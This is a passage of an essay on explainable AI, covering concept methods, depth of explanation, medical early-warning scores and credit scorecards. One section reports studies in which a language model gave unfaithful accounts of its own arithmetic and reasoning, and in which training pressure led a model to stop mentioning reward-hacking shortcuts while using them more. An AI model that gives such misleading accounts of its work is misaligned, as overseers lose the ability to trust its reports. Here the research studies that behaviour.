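They then worked with four grandmasters who had each held a world championship title. The grandmasters solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. Together, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved. One went from 0 to 5 out of 12, but another went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

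The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and note that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The lesson may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although the researchers think players this strong would be less susceptible to that. A comparison group that studied surprising moves unrelated to the test concepts would have helped settle whether this happened.

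If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so without foreign terms or new words. They could also discuss individual moves in the language of chess. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another, a grandmaster called part of the plan "not natural" but could say what the moves achieved. It was much harder to say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. The researchers' best description of one concept was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is little help in finding the next move. The researchers suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

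### Testing a network for human concepts

Other researchers try to keep to the terms of the domain while still using neural networks. Kim and colleagues introduced one such method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in the same paper as the heat map experiment. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. They collect photographs of striped things and some random photographs, run both through the network, and find the boundary that best separates the two sets of internal activity. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, v, represents "striped". For each photograph of a zebra they calculate

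S = ∇h · v

where h is the network's score for "zebra" and ∇h describes how that score responds to small changes in the internal activity. If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV result is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Since even a meaningless set of photographs yields some direction, the researchers repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard concepts whose results don't differ consistently from one half.

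They also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease, grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw this wanted to tell the network to give that sign less weight at grade 1. This is only one doctor's reaction, but a heat map would not have named the sign, and the doctor could use the medical term to connect the error with a probable cause.

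The calculation is as foreign to medicine as gradient tracing, so the doctor has to trust that the direction labelled "aneurysm" stands for aneurysms, which isn't guaranteed. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example photographs showed people in suits. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's direction can be inconsistent between layers of the network, mixed with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. TCAV also tests only the concepts that somebody chooses to test, so it could not have found the unnamed ones in AlphaZero.

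### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human concepts from the input, such as black wings in a photograph of a bird, and then uses these predictions to name the species. Experts can correct a concept and see how the answer changes. For example, a radiologist could correct a model that missed bone spurs in an X-ray.

The main fault of these models is leakage, in which the concept values carry information that the concepts themselves don't contain. Suppose a crate model reports "long" with a score of 0.81. During training, the first stage might have come to use the second decimal place to record whether the crate is heavy, and the second stage might have come to rely on it. A packer would see only that the crate is long. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

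Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy possible with the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 85%, the other five points must have come from information beyond those concepts. When the packer corrects 0.81 to a definite 1, the extra information hidden in that number disappears and the prediction may get worse.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists several faults besides leakage: the models capture only some of what the concepts mean, assume that concepts are independent, are fragile when the input changes slightly, and respond unpredictably to correction.

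One remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before the second stage, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this ad hoc. A newer design, in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), also represents how concepts depend on one another and showed no sign of leakage in two tests. In one test, the researchers replaced the model's concept predictions with the true values, which should not reduce accuracy if the second stage relies on what the concepts mean. An older design that works without human concept labels leaked strongly.

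Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage, because the list of concepts is usually incomplete. On a set of bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unnamed values reached 73.3%, and it improved more as people corrected its concepts. It had this advantage only because its training penalised mistakes when all the concepts were correct, which encouraged it to use them. The two models also relied on nearly the same concepts. For each species, about 4.3 of their five largest weights matched, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the restricted model trained from different starting points.

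Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than an equally partial explanation of a poor one. That is reasonable as long as users know the explanation is partial. A birdwatcher who reads "black wings" should also learn that 500 unnamed numbers may have affected the answer. But the experiment deliberately used only 22 concepts, and birdwatchers have names for many more features, so the gap between 47.6% and 73.3% doesn't show that existing words are inadequate for birds.

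## What makes an explanation deep

An explanation in familiar words can still be shallow. A doctor can understand every term in the rule that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for asthma patients without knowing why their risk was lower. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call an explanation deep if knowledge from the domain supports it. Researchers who built medical advice programs in the 1980s wanted the programs to contain the reasons for their advice. Some philosophers of science measure depth by how much circumstances can change before the explanation fails.

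### Support from domain knowledge

Kepler's laws of planetary motion gained this kind of support only after his death. The third law relates the time T that a planet takes to go round the sun to its average distance a from the sun. With T in years and a in multiples of the earth's own distance, the law is

T² = a³

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the earth is. The cube of 5.2 is about 140.6, and the square root of that is about 11.9, the length of Jupiter's year in earth years. Kepler published the law in 1619. Astronomers could understand it and apply it to any planet, but they had no accepted theory of why it held, so in the terms of the 2020 chapter it was explainable but not explained. Kepler suggested, wrongly, that a force from the rotating sun swept the planets along.

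In 1687 Newton derived Kepler's laws from his own laws of motion and gravity. If we ignore the planet's own small mass, his version of the third law in the same units is

T² = a³ / M

where M is the mass of the central body as a multiple of the sun's mass. For the planets M is 1, so the formula reduces to Kepler's. It also covers Jupiter's moons, for which M is about one thousandth.

Kepler's formula was the same in 1700 as in 1619, and only the knowledge around it had changed. So an explanation can become deep in this sense without anyone altering it. A rule that a program finds in hospital records today might likewise be explained in ten years, if medical research discovers why it holds.

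The example also shows that the support has to stop somewhere. Newton could not say what caused gravity, and Leibniz objected that one body could not attract another across empty space. An astronomer who shared that objection could accept Newton's calculations and still deny that they explained the planets' motion.

### Reasons kept in the program

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, used several hundred if-then rules. When a doctor asked why it needed some piece of information, it displayed the rule it was applying. William Clancey wanted to teach medical students from these rules, but as he described in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), the rules didn't include the medical reasons behind them. For example, one rule excluded tetracycline for patients under eight years old. The drug binds to calcium in growing bones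 and teeth and discolours the teeth, but the program didn't contain this reason, so it could only display the rule again.

A doctor needs to know the reason for the rule when a case doesn't fit it. A pregnant woman is over the rule's age limit of eight, but her baby's teeth are forming, so the same reason applies to her. Conversely, doctors now treat young children who have Rocky Mountain spotted fever with doxycycline, a related drug that binds calcium less readily, because the disease can kill within days. Someone who knew only the rule could not tell that the first case was dangerous or that the second was a sensible exception.

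William Swartout's XPLAIN, described in 1983, was an attempt to preserve the reasons behind a program's steps. Swartout applied it to a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. An earlier version could describe its steps in English, such as reducing the dose if the patient's calcium was high, but could not justify them. Swartout gave XPLAIN medical facts, including that too much digitalis can disturb the heart's rhythm and that high calcium makes this more likely. He also gave it general principles of treatment, such as allowing for anything that makes a drug's dangerous effects more likely. XPLAIN then wrote the advice program from these facts and principles and recorded how it did so. If a doctor asked why the program checked calcium, XPLAIN could trace the step back to the medical fact behind it.

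By this standard, depth depends on whether the explanation itself contains the reason. Most doctors know about tetracycline's effect on teeth, so MYCIN's rule counts as explained for them under Kovalerchuk and colleagues' definition, even though the program contained no reason for it. A patient who knows no medicine would get the reason from a program like XPLAIN but not from MYCIN. Similarly, a table of planetary periods calculated from Kepler's law is as shallow today as it was in 1619, but a textbook that derives the law from gravity is deeper.

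Reasons are harder to add to models that learn from past cases than to MYCIN. MYCIN's developers had reasons for its rules but left those reasons out because the program could run without them. Nobody has a medical reason for an individual weight in a trained network, because training sets the weights to whatever values fit the outcomes. People can only supply reasons afterwards, and those reasons may have nothing to do with how the model works.

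### Answers to what-if questions

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, point out that philosophers had written extensively about explanation but had hardly tried to say what makes one explanation deeper than another. They start from the idea that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on. A generalisation explains an outcome only if it correctly predicts how the outcome would change if someone altered one of the conditions it cites. The alteration must be an intervention, meaning it affects the outcome only through that condition, as in a well-controlled experiment.

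One generalisation is deeper than another if it stays true under a wider range of interventions and so answers more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. This property, called invariance, comes in degrees, and Woodward adds in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that a generalisation can have it despite exceptions.

Galileo's law of falling bodies is one of their examples:

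h = 4.9t²

Here h is the height of the drop in metres and t is the time in seconds. A stone that falls 44.1 metres takes three seconds, and the law also gives the right time for a drop of 20 metres. It fails on Mars, and it fails for drops that are large compared with the earth's radius. For short drops, Newton's laws give

h = (GM / 2R²) × t²

where G is a constant and M and R are the mass and radius of the planet. With the figures for Mars, the same drop takes nearly five seconds. Newton's version is deeper because it turns something that Galileo's law took for granted, the planet, into variables that anyone can change in the formula. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that this may be the most fundamental way for one explanation to be deeper than another.

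They distinguish depth from wider coverage. Joining Galileo's law to a law about gases would give a statement that applies to both stones and balloons, but we would learn nothing more about what the time of a fall depends on. The same distinction applies to predictive models. A pneumonia model that is accurate at forty hospitals instead of one has wider coverage, but nobody has learned what would happen if doctors changed the treatment.

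Hitchcock and Woodward also discuss a weighted sum. Suppose that the height Y of a plant depends on the water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. If changing the water or fertiliser would change the height by about the amount the formula gives, then the formula explains the height. It's a shallow explanation, though. A gardener who pours on a whole season's water on the last day won't get a tall plant. Separate terms for each week's water would deal with that, and a theory of how plants grow would deal with much more. By contrast, a falling barometer doesn't explain the rain at all, because nobody can bring on rain by moving the needle. So there is a minimum standard for an explanation, and above it there are degrees of depth.

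By this standard, Kepler's third law was already a shallow explanation in 1619. It correctly implies that a planet four times as far out as the earth would take eight years to go round, but we can't use it to work out what would happen if the sun had four times its mass. Newton's version shows that every planet's year would be half as long. Kovalerchuk and colleagues have to classify the law one way before Newton and another way after him, while Hitchcock and Woodward can say that Newton improved an explanation astronomers already had.

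The asthma rule might pass the minimum test. Asthma patients received more aggressive treatment, so developing asthma might really have lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death at those hospitals. But the rule would hold only while the hospitals kept treating these patients that way. A deeper explanation would include treatment as a variable. Doctors who rejected the rule because it contradicted medical knowledge were right not to use it, but the better objection is that it left out treatment, which affected the risk.

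The reason missing from MYCIN adds a different kind of depth by filling in the steps between giving the drug and the discoloured teeth. Hitchcock and Woodward attribute to the philosopher David Lewis the idea that an explanation is deeper when it gives more of an event's causal history, and they regard this kind of depth as a useful addition to their own. In this case the two kinds go together, because a doctor who knows the steps can also tell which other patients and drugs to worry about.

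Hitchcock and Woodward admit that depth can conflict with accuracy. A formula fitted to one species of plant may predict its height better than a general theory of growth does. A deeper explanation can also be harder to follow. A description of every molecule involved would hold under more changes than anything a doctor says about calcium, but it would be useless at a bedside. They measure what information an explanation contains, so their account doesn't settle how much of it a particular reader can use.

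### Faithfulness to the model

An account can meet all of these standards and still be wrong about the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case, which researchers found by tracing the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path through the network estimates the total roughly, while another works out the last digit exactly. The network then combines the two results. An estimate in the low or middle nineties and a last digit of 5 give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1.

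Carrying is an excellent explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, but it isn't how Claude added them. The explanation uses the vocabulary of arithmetic, the theory of place value supports it, and it works for any other pair of numbers. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without that guide. The explanation would satisfy a teacher who wanted to show a child how to add, but it would mislead a programmer who wanted to know which sums Claude might get wrong.

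In other cases, the model may not have done the calculation it describes. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described doing a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they hinted at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the written steps did match the computation. The same model can therefore give both faithful and unfaithful explanations, and a reader can't tell them apart by how sensible they sound.

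Researchers can check an account of a model by intervening in the model. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the network had used Texas as an intermediate step, and it is the sort of evidence that Hitchcock and Woodward ask for. The method has serious limits. Anthropic says that it captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours.

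An account can also be unfaithful because of what it leaves out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

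When the developers hid the reasoning from the training process in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Training pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts in the other run, although the comparable run was small and not part of any released product. Every sentence of the reasoning that remained could have been true, and the reasoning could still have misled anyone who relied on it to find the shortcuts.

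The result also suggests a risk in training models to give explanations that experts like. If developers reward explanations for agreeing with medical theory, a model may learn to cite medical theory regardless of what its prediction was based on. Google's run didn't test this, but the pressure would be similar. XPLAIN avoided the problem because its explanations used the same facts it had used to write the program.

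### Accepted by experts

Kovalerchuk and colleagues' definition of "explained" makes an expert's acceptance decisive, and experts can be wrong in both directions.

People have rejected true findings that didn't fit their theories. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from more than 10% in 1846 to under 2% in 1848. Many doctors still rejected his conclusion, partly because they had no theory of infection that would make sense of it. Under the definition, the finding was true in 1848 but not yet explained, which is a reasonable description.

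It works less well when experts accept a false account. The statistician William Farr found that death rates in London's 1849 cholera epidemic were steadily lower in districts higher above the Thames, and he wrote a formula that fitted the figures well. According to the leading medical theory, cholera came from bad air, which should be thickest near the river. Farr's formula was therefore both accurate and supported by domain knowledge, but people were catching cholera from the water, which tended to be dirtier in low-lying districts. An intervention would have exposed the mistake, because moving a family uphill would not have protected them if they had kept drinking the same water.

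Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, imagines a lecturer who teaches that black holes inside cells produce nerve signals. The students understand the lecture and repeat it in the exam, so the lecturer has successfully delivered an explanation, but it is false. Another lecturer might give an accurate account that leaves everyone confused. Craver argues that whether people accept an explanation is a matter for psychologists, and that a philosophical theory should specify when they ought to accept it. He thinks this depends on whether the explanation describes what actually produces the phenomenon. On that view, Farr's formula never explained the epidemic, however many doctors agreed with it.

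Mathematics raises a different problem, because experts may have excellent grounds for accepting a proof that none of them understands. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no human-readable paper. The next day the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes their "full confidence" in the proof and reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages.

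Alpöge published a note with a rough outline of the argument, but it made no sense to experts. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought distilling its ideas would take years. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and placed this one furthest from proofs that people can read.

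People can understand some proofs by AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs used to both show that a theorem was true and pass on the ideas that made it true, so that any mathematician could in principle check the argument without trusting anyone else. A formal proof can show that a theorem is true without passing on those ideas. De Toffoli and Duede admit that proofs written for people often contain gaps and small mistakes, which is why mathematicians value formal ones.

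The Riemann proof shows that the definition of "explained" is ambiguous. Mathematicians accept the proof, and every step in it follows from the axioms of mathematics. If that is enough support from domain knowledge, the proof is explained but not explainable, because nobody understands it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues can't have wanted that. They could reply that mathematicians are trusting Lean rather than relying on number theory. But then the definition should require the expert to follow the supporting reasoning as well as accept the result.

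Hitchcock and Woodward's standard can help here too. They quote the philosopher Mark Steiner, who held that an explanatory proof lets the reader see how the theorem would change if one replaced the objects it is about. Someone could alter a definition in Alpöge's code and see which lines then fail the check. That would answer a what-if question mechanically, but it would still take a mathematician to see why they failed.

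Once mathematicians have a readable account, they will need to check that it matches the code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's announced result about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow. The result came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper shows that the two don't correspond, so the computer's approval of the Lean proof gave no assurance about the written one. Claude's account of carrying has the same fault, because the readable version describes a different method from the one that produced the result.

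### Vocabulary, support and faithfulness

The table separates three properties that people often assume go together. "Domain vocabulary" means words that the reader in question already uses at work.

| Account | Reader | Domain vocabulary | Domain support | Faithful to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPLAIN's reason for checking calcium | Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude's description of carrying the 1 | Teacher | Yes | Yes | No |
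| The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death | Doctor | Yes | No | Yes |
| The story that the crate model responds to red paint | Packer | Yes | No | No |
| The tide predictor's sum of cosines | Sailor | No | Yes | Yes |
| The crate formula | Packer | No | No | Yes |

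## Whether a weighted sum of attributes can be an explanation

The crate formula gives a packer a faithful account of the program, but not in the terms or theory of packing. Kovalerchuk and colleagues think most linear models have the same problem for doctors and lenders, because they add up measurements of different kinds.

### Adding a blood pressure to a temperature

Their argument has four steps:

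1. Most data sets contain heterogeneous attributes, which measure different kinds of quantity. A patient's record may include a blood pressure, a cholesterol level and a temperature.
2. A sum of such attributes has no meaning in the domain. Doctors don't speak of the sum of a blood pressure and a temperature.
3. A linear model predicts from such a sum, so an explanation of how it predicts has to use the sum.
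4. An explanation that uses a sum with no meaning in the domain is at best a quasi-explanation.

They make an exception for homogeneous attributes, which all measure the same thing, such as the price of a share on successive days. But they warn that even these sums may be meaningless, and give the example of a weighted sum of a patient's systolic blood pressure (the pressure while the heart is pumping) and diastolic blood pressure (the pressure while it rests between beats).

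The example is poor because doctors use two weighted sums of systolic and diastolic pressure. Mean arterial pressure, which approximates the average pressure over a whole heartbeat, is roughly one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, or about 93 for a patient with a reading of 120 over 80. The diastolic pressure gets more weight because the heart spends more of each beat resting than pumping. Pulse pressure is the systolic pressure minus the diastolic, or 40 for the same patient. A training program might instead arrive at weights of 0.7 and 0.1, and a doctor would struggle to say what that sum measured. So whether such a sum means anything depends on whether there is a reason for its weights.

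### Weights have units

The argument also overlooks the units of the weights. Suppose a hospital predicts how many extra days a patient will stay from this formula:

0.5 × (degrees above 37) + 0.04 × (systolic pressure below 120)

The first weight is half a day per degree, and the second is 0.04 days per millimetre of mercury, the unit of blood pressure. A patient with a temperature of 39°C and a systolic pressure of 95 gets 1 + 1 = 2 extra days. The formula converts both measurements into days before adding them, so it never adds a temperature to a blood pressure.

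This reply shows that the total makes sense as a quantity, but not that a degree of fever adds half a day to every patient's stay, whatever their blood pressure. The tide predictor's sum is better supported, because tides add together in the sea in nearly the same way.

Räz argues only that people can understand linear models, and sets aside whether the models help people understand the world. The point about units helps people understand the hospital's formula, but Kovalerchuk and colleagues want doctors to understand patients.

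The reply is also weaker when the output is not an everyday quantity like days. The first weight in the crate formula is 0.2 kilograms per decimetre, so the total is in kilograms, but it isn't the mass of anything. The size of the total is also arbitrary. If the programmers multiplied both weights and the cut-off by ten, every crate would stay in the same class, but a crate that had scored 10 would score 100.

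### Log-odds as a measure of evidence

Logistic regression, a common way of sorting cases into two classes, gives the total a fixed meaning. If p is the probability that a patient has a disease, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the total is the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …

For example, suppose the first patient's probability is 20%, which corresponds to odds of 0.25. A second patient is two degrees hotter, which adds 0.6 to the total, and has a systolic pressure 30 points lower, which adds another 0.6. Each addition of 0.6 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so the higher temperature raises the probability from 20% to 31%, and the lower pressure then raises it to 45%.

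Few doctors think in logarithms, but many learn a version of this calculation for interpreting diagnostic tests. They start with the odds that a patient has a disease and multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the test result is among people with the disease than among people without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + ln(ratio for finding 1) + ln(ratio for finding 2) + …

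This is the best reason for adding unlike attributes. A temperature and a blood pressure have no common physical unit, but both can be evidence of the same infection. The formula follows from the laws of probability if the findings are independent of each other, both among people with the disease and among people without it. A fast pulse and a low blood pressure often aren't independent, because the heart tends to speed up when the pressure falls. Counting each at full strength would then count some of the evidence twice. Training can reduce the weights to compensate, but a weight then no longer measures the strength of one finding by itself.

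Even a correct weighted sum measures only how strongly the findings support a conclusion. Log-odds can be a reason to believe that a patient has an infection without explaining why the patient has it, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm but doesn't explain it.

### A sum that hospitals use

Hospitals across Britain add up different kinds of measurements every day to help staff notice patients who are getting worse. They use the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the current version of a score the college launched in 2012. Each of six measurements gets 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2 points. The table shows the calculation for one imaginary patient.

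| Measurement | Patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98 | 2 |
| Pulse | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.6°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **7** |

A total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review, and 7 or more calls for an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. This patient needs the emergency team although no single measurement is extreme enough to score 3. A patient can reach 12 this way, with 2 points for each of five measurements and 2 for extra oxygen.

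There is good evidence that the total is useful. The Royal College of Physicians reports a study of almost 200,000 sets of observations from one British hospital, in which the original score was better than 33 others at identifying patients who would have a cardiac arrest, go unexpectedly into intensive care or die within 24 hours. In another study, of 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those whose first score was 4 or less died within 30 days, compared with 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more. Relying on single measurements works less well. Escalating care whenever any one measurement scored 3, rather than waiting for a total of 5, would have increased staff workload by 40% and detected only 3% more of the bad outcomes.

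Kovalerchuk and colleagues could reply that NEWS2 doesn't add a temperature to a blood pressure either, because it first converts each measurement into points that all measure how abnormal a reading is. NEWS2 also isn't a linear model of the original measurements. A temperature of 35°C scores 3, 37°C scores 0 and 39.5°C scores 2, and no single weight on temperature could make the points fall and then rise.

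This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that people can add different kinds of attributes once they have converted them to a common unit, and the weights in a linear model do that conversion too. NEWS2 also has an agreement about what the unit means, which physiology alone did not determine. The college's working group looked at data and existing scores, and adjusted the points using its members' clinical opinion, so a temperature of 38.6°C and a pulse of 104 count equally partly because of the group's judgement.

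### Familiar or explanatory?

Kovalerchuk and colleagues objected in 2020 that the sum of a blood pressure and a temperature "is not a part of the medical language". By then most British hospitals were using a score that combined the two, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), and the Royal College of Physicians was praising it for giving staff "a common language". In *Suspected sepsis in people aged 16 or over* (2025), NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, tells hospitals and ambulance crews to use the updated version, NEWS2, for most adults with suspected sepsis. "A NEWS of 7" is therefore a medical term now. Kovalerchuk and colleagues' chapter excludes terms that have no meaning in the domain "yet", so by its wording a sum can stop being foreign because people have adopted it.

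But a nurse who reports a score of 7 tells a doctor how urgently to come, not what is wrong. The college treats finding the cause as a separate job that starts after a high score has alerted staff. Medical knowledge gives some support for adding the points. Sepsis can disturb a patient's breathing, circulation and consciousness at the same time, so several mild abnormalities together may be more worrying than one. This supports using some kind of total, but it doesn't justify giving a pulse of 104 exactly half as many points as a systolic pressure of 98.

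The original score could also mislead people who treated its points as a measure of the illness itself. Too much oxygen can harm some patients with chronic lung disease, so doctors aim to keep their oxygen saturation between 88% and 92%. Such a patient with a saturation of 90% on extra oxygen got 3 points for the low saturation and 2 for the oxygen. Raising the saturation to 97% would have cut the total from 5 to 2 while putting the patient in danger. The review group worried that staff might give too much oxygen to bring the score down. In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the score predicted risk but was wrong about the effect of an intervention.

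NEWS2 added a second scale for these patients, on which the patient scores 2 at a saturation of 90% and 5 at 97%, so the right treatment now gives the lower score. Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, still list reliance on "normal" measurements as a limitation of the score. In its chart *Evaluating risk of severe illness or death in acute healthcare settings* (2025), NICE tells clinicians to consider raising a patient's risk level above the one the score gives if they have another cause for concern.

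This fault was easy to find because anyone could read the points. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models matters insofar as it might prevent people from making sure that a model works for new patients, or from using it to make good decisions. NEWS2 does well by that test. A doctor who knows the parts of the sum can tell when to overrule it. The sum explains why the hospital sent for the emergency team, but the doctor still has to explain the illness.

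### Credit scorecards

Lenders use sums in a similar way. A credit scorecard divides each attribute into bands, gives points for each band and compares the total with a cut-off. The following card is invented and much shorter than a real one. Its cut-off is 120 points.

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | None 70, one 40, more than one 0 |
| Share of credit limit in use | Under 30% 55, from 30% to 70% 35, over 70% 10 |
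| Time in present job | Over five years 45, one to five years 30, under one year 15 |

An applicant has missed one payment, is using 80% of the available credit and has been in the same job for eight years. The applicant's score is 40 + 10 + 45 = 95, so the lender refuses the application.

Lenders often scale the points so that adding a fixed number, such as 20, doubles the odds of repayment. If applicants who score 120 repay at odds of 20 to 1, then those who score 100 repay at 10 to 1, and this applicant's odds are about 8 to 1. The points are therefore log-odds in a different unit. Log-odds have a practical meaning for lenders, who can use the odds to decide how much to lend and what interest to charge.

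The total has a clear meaning for the lender, but this doesn't make it an explanation of default. This applicant gets 30 fewer points for the missed payment than someone with a perfect record, and 30 more for eight years in a job than someone who had just started. These differences cancel out as evidence, but that doesn't show whether staying in a job makes up for whatever caused the missed payment.

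### What the law asks of a formula

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the European Union's Court of Justice considered whether giving someone a formula counts as explaining a credit decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the bands behind those values, which together would have been something like a complete scorecard.

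The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy this right merely by handing over a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. But the Austrian court could find it enough for the company to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

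This right covers more than the decisions a lender's own computer makes. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that the Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score also counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

Like Kovalerchuk and colleagues, the Court found that a formula may not be an explanation, but it objected to complexity and did not discuss adding unlike attributes. A short scorecard might therefore count as an explanation where a long formula would not. The Court also had in mind an explanation for a customer, not a domain expert. For the applicant with 95 points, a suitable explanation might be that the lender would have accepted them if they had been using 70% of their credit limit or less, which would have raised their score by 25 points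 to exactly 120. The lender can work this out from the sum without showing it to the applicant.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender who refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or to say how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary describes ways of choosing the reasons, one of which is to compare the applicant's points on each attribute with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those averages are 55 for missed payments, 35 for credit use and 30 for time in the job. The applicant falls short by 15 points on missed payments and 25 on credit use, but is 15 points above the average on time in the job. The lender would therefore give credit use as the first reason and the missed payment as the second.

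This method depends on addition, because the lender can compare attributes only if the model gives each one separate points. But the reasons explain very little about lending. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An applicant can learn that credit use was the problem without learning why people who use more of their limit are less likely to repay, or whether the lender knows why.

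### Replacing the line with a staircase

Kovalerchuk and colleagues propose to convert each linear model into logical rules that contain no sums. For the crate formula, they would replace the sloping line between the two classes on the chart with a staircase and write one rule for each step. With steps 10 decimetres wide, the rules could be:

| Length of crate in decimetres | Class 1 if it weighs more than |
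|---|---|
| Under 10 | 9 kg |
| 10 to under 20 | 7 kg |
| 20 to under 30 | 5 kg |
| 30 to under 40 | 3 kg |
| 40 or more | 1 kg |

A packer can use this table without adding decimetres to kilograms, but it is somewhat less accurate than the formula and takes up much more space. The formula puts the crate that is 50 decimetres long and weighs half a kilogram in class 1, but the last rule puts it in class 2. Narrower steps would reduce such errors. Halving the width of the steps roughly halves the area in which the staircase and the line disagree, but doubles the number of rules.

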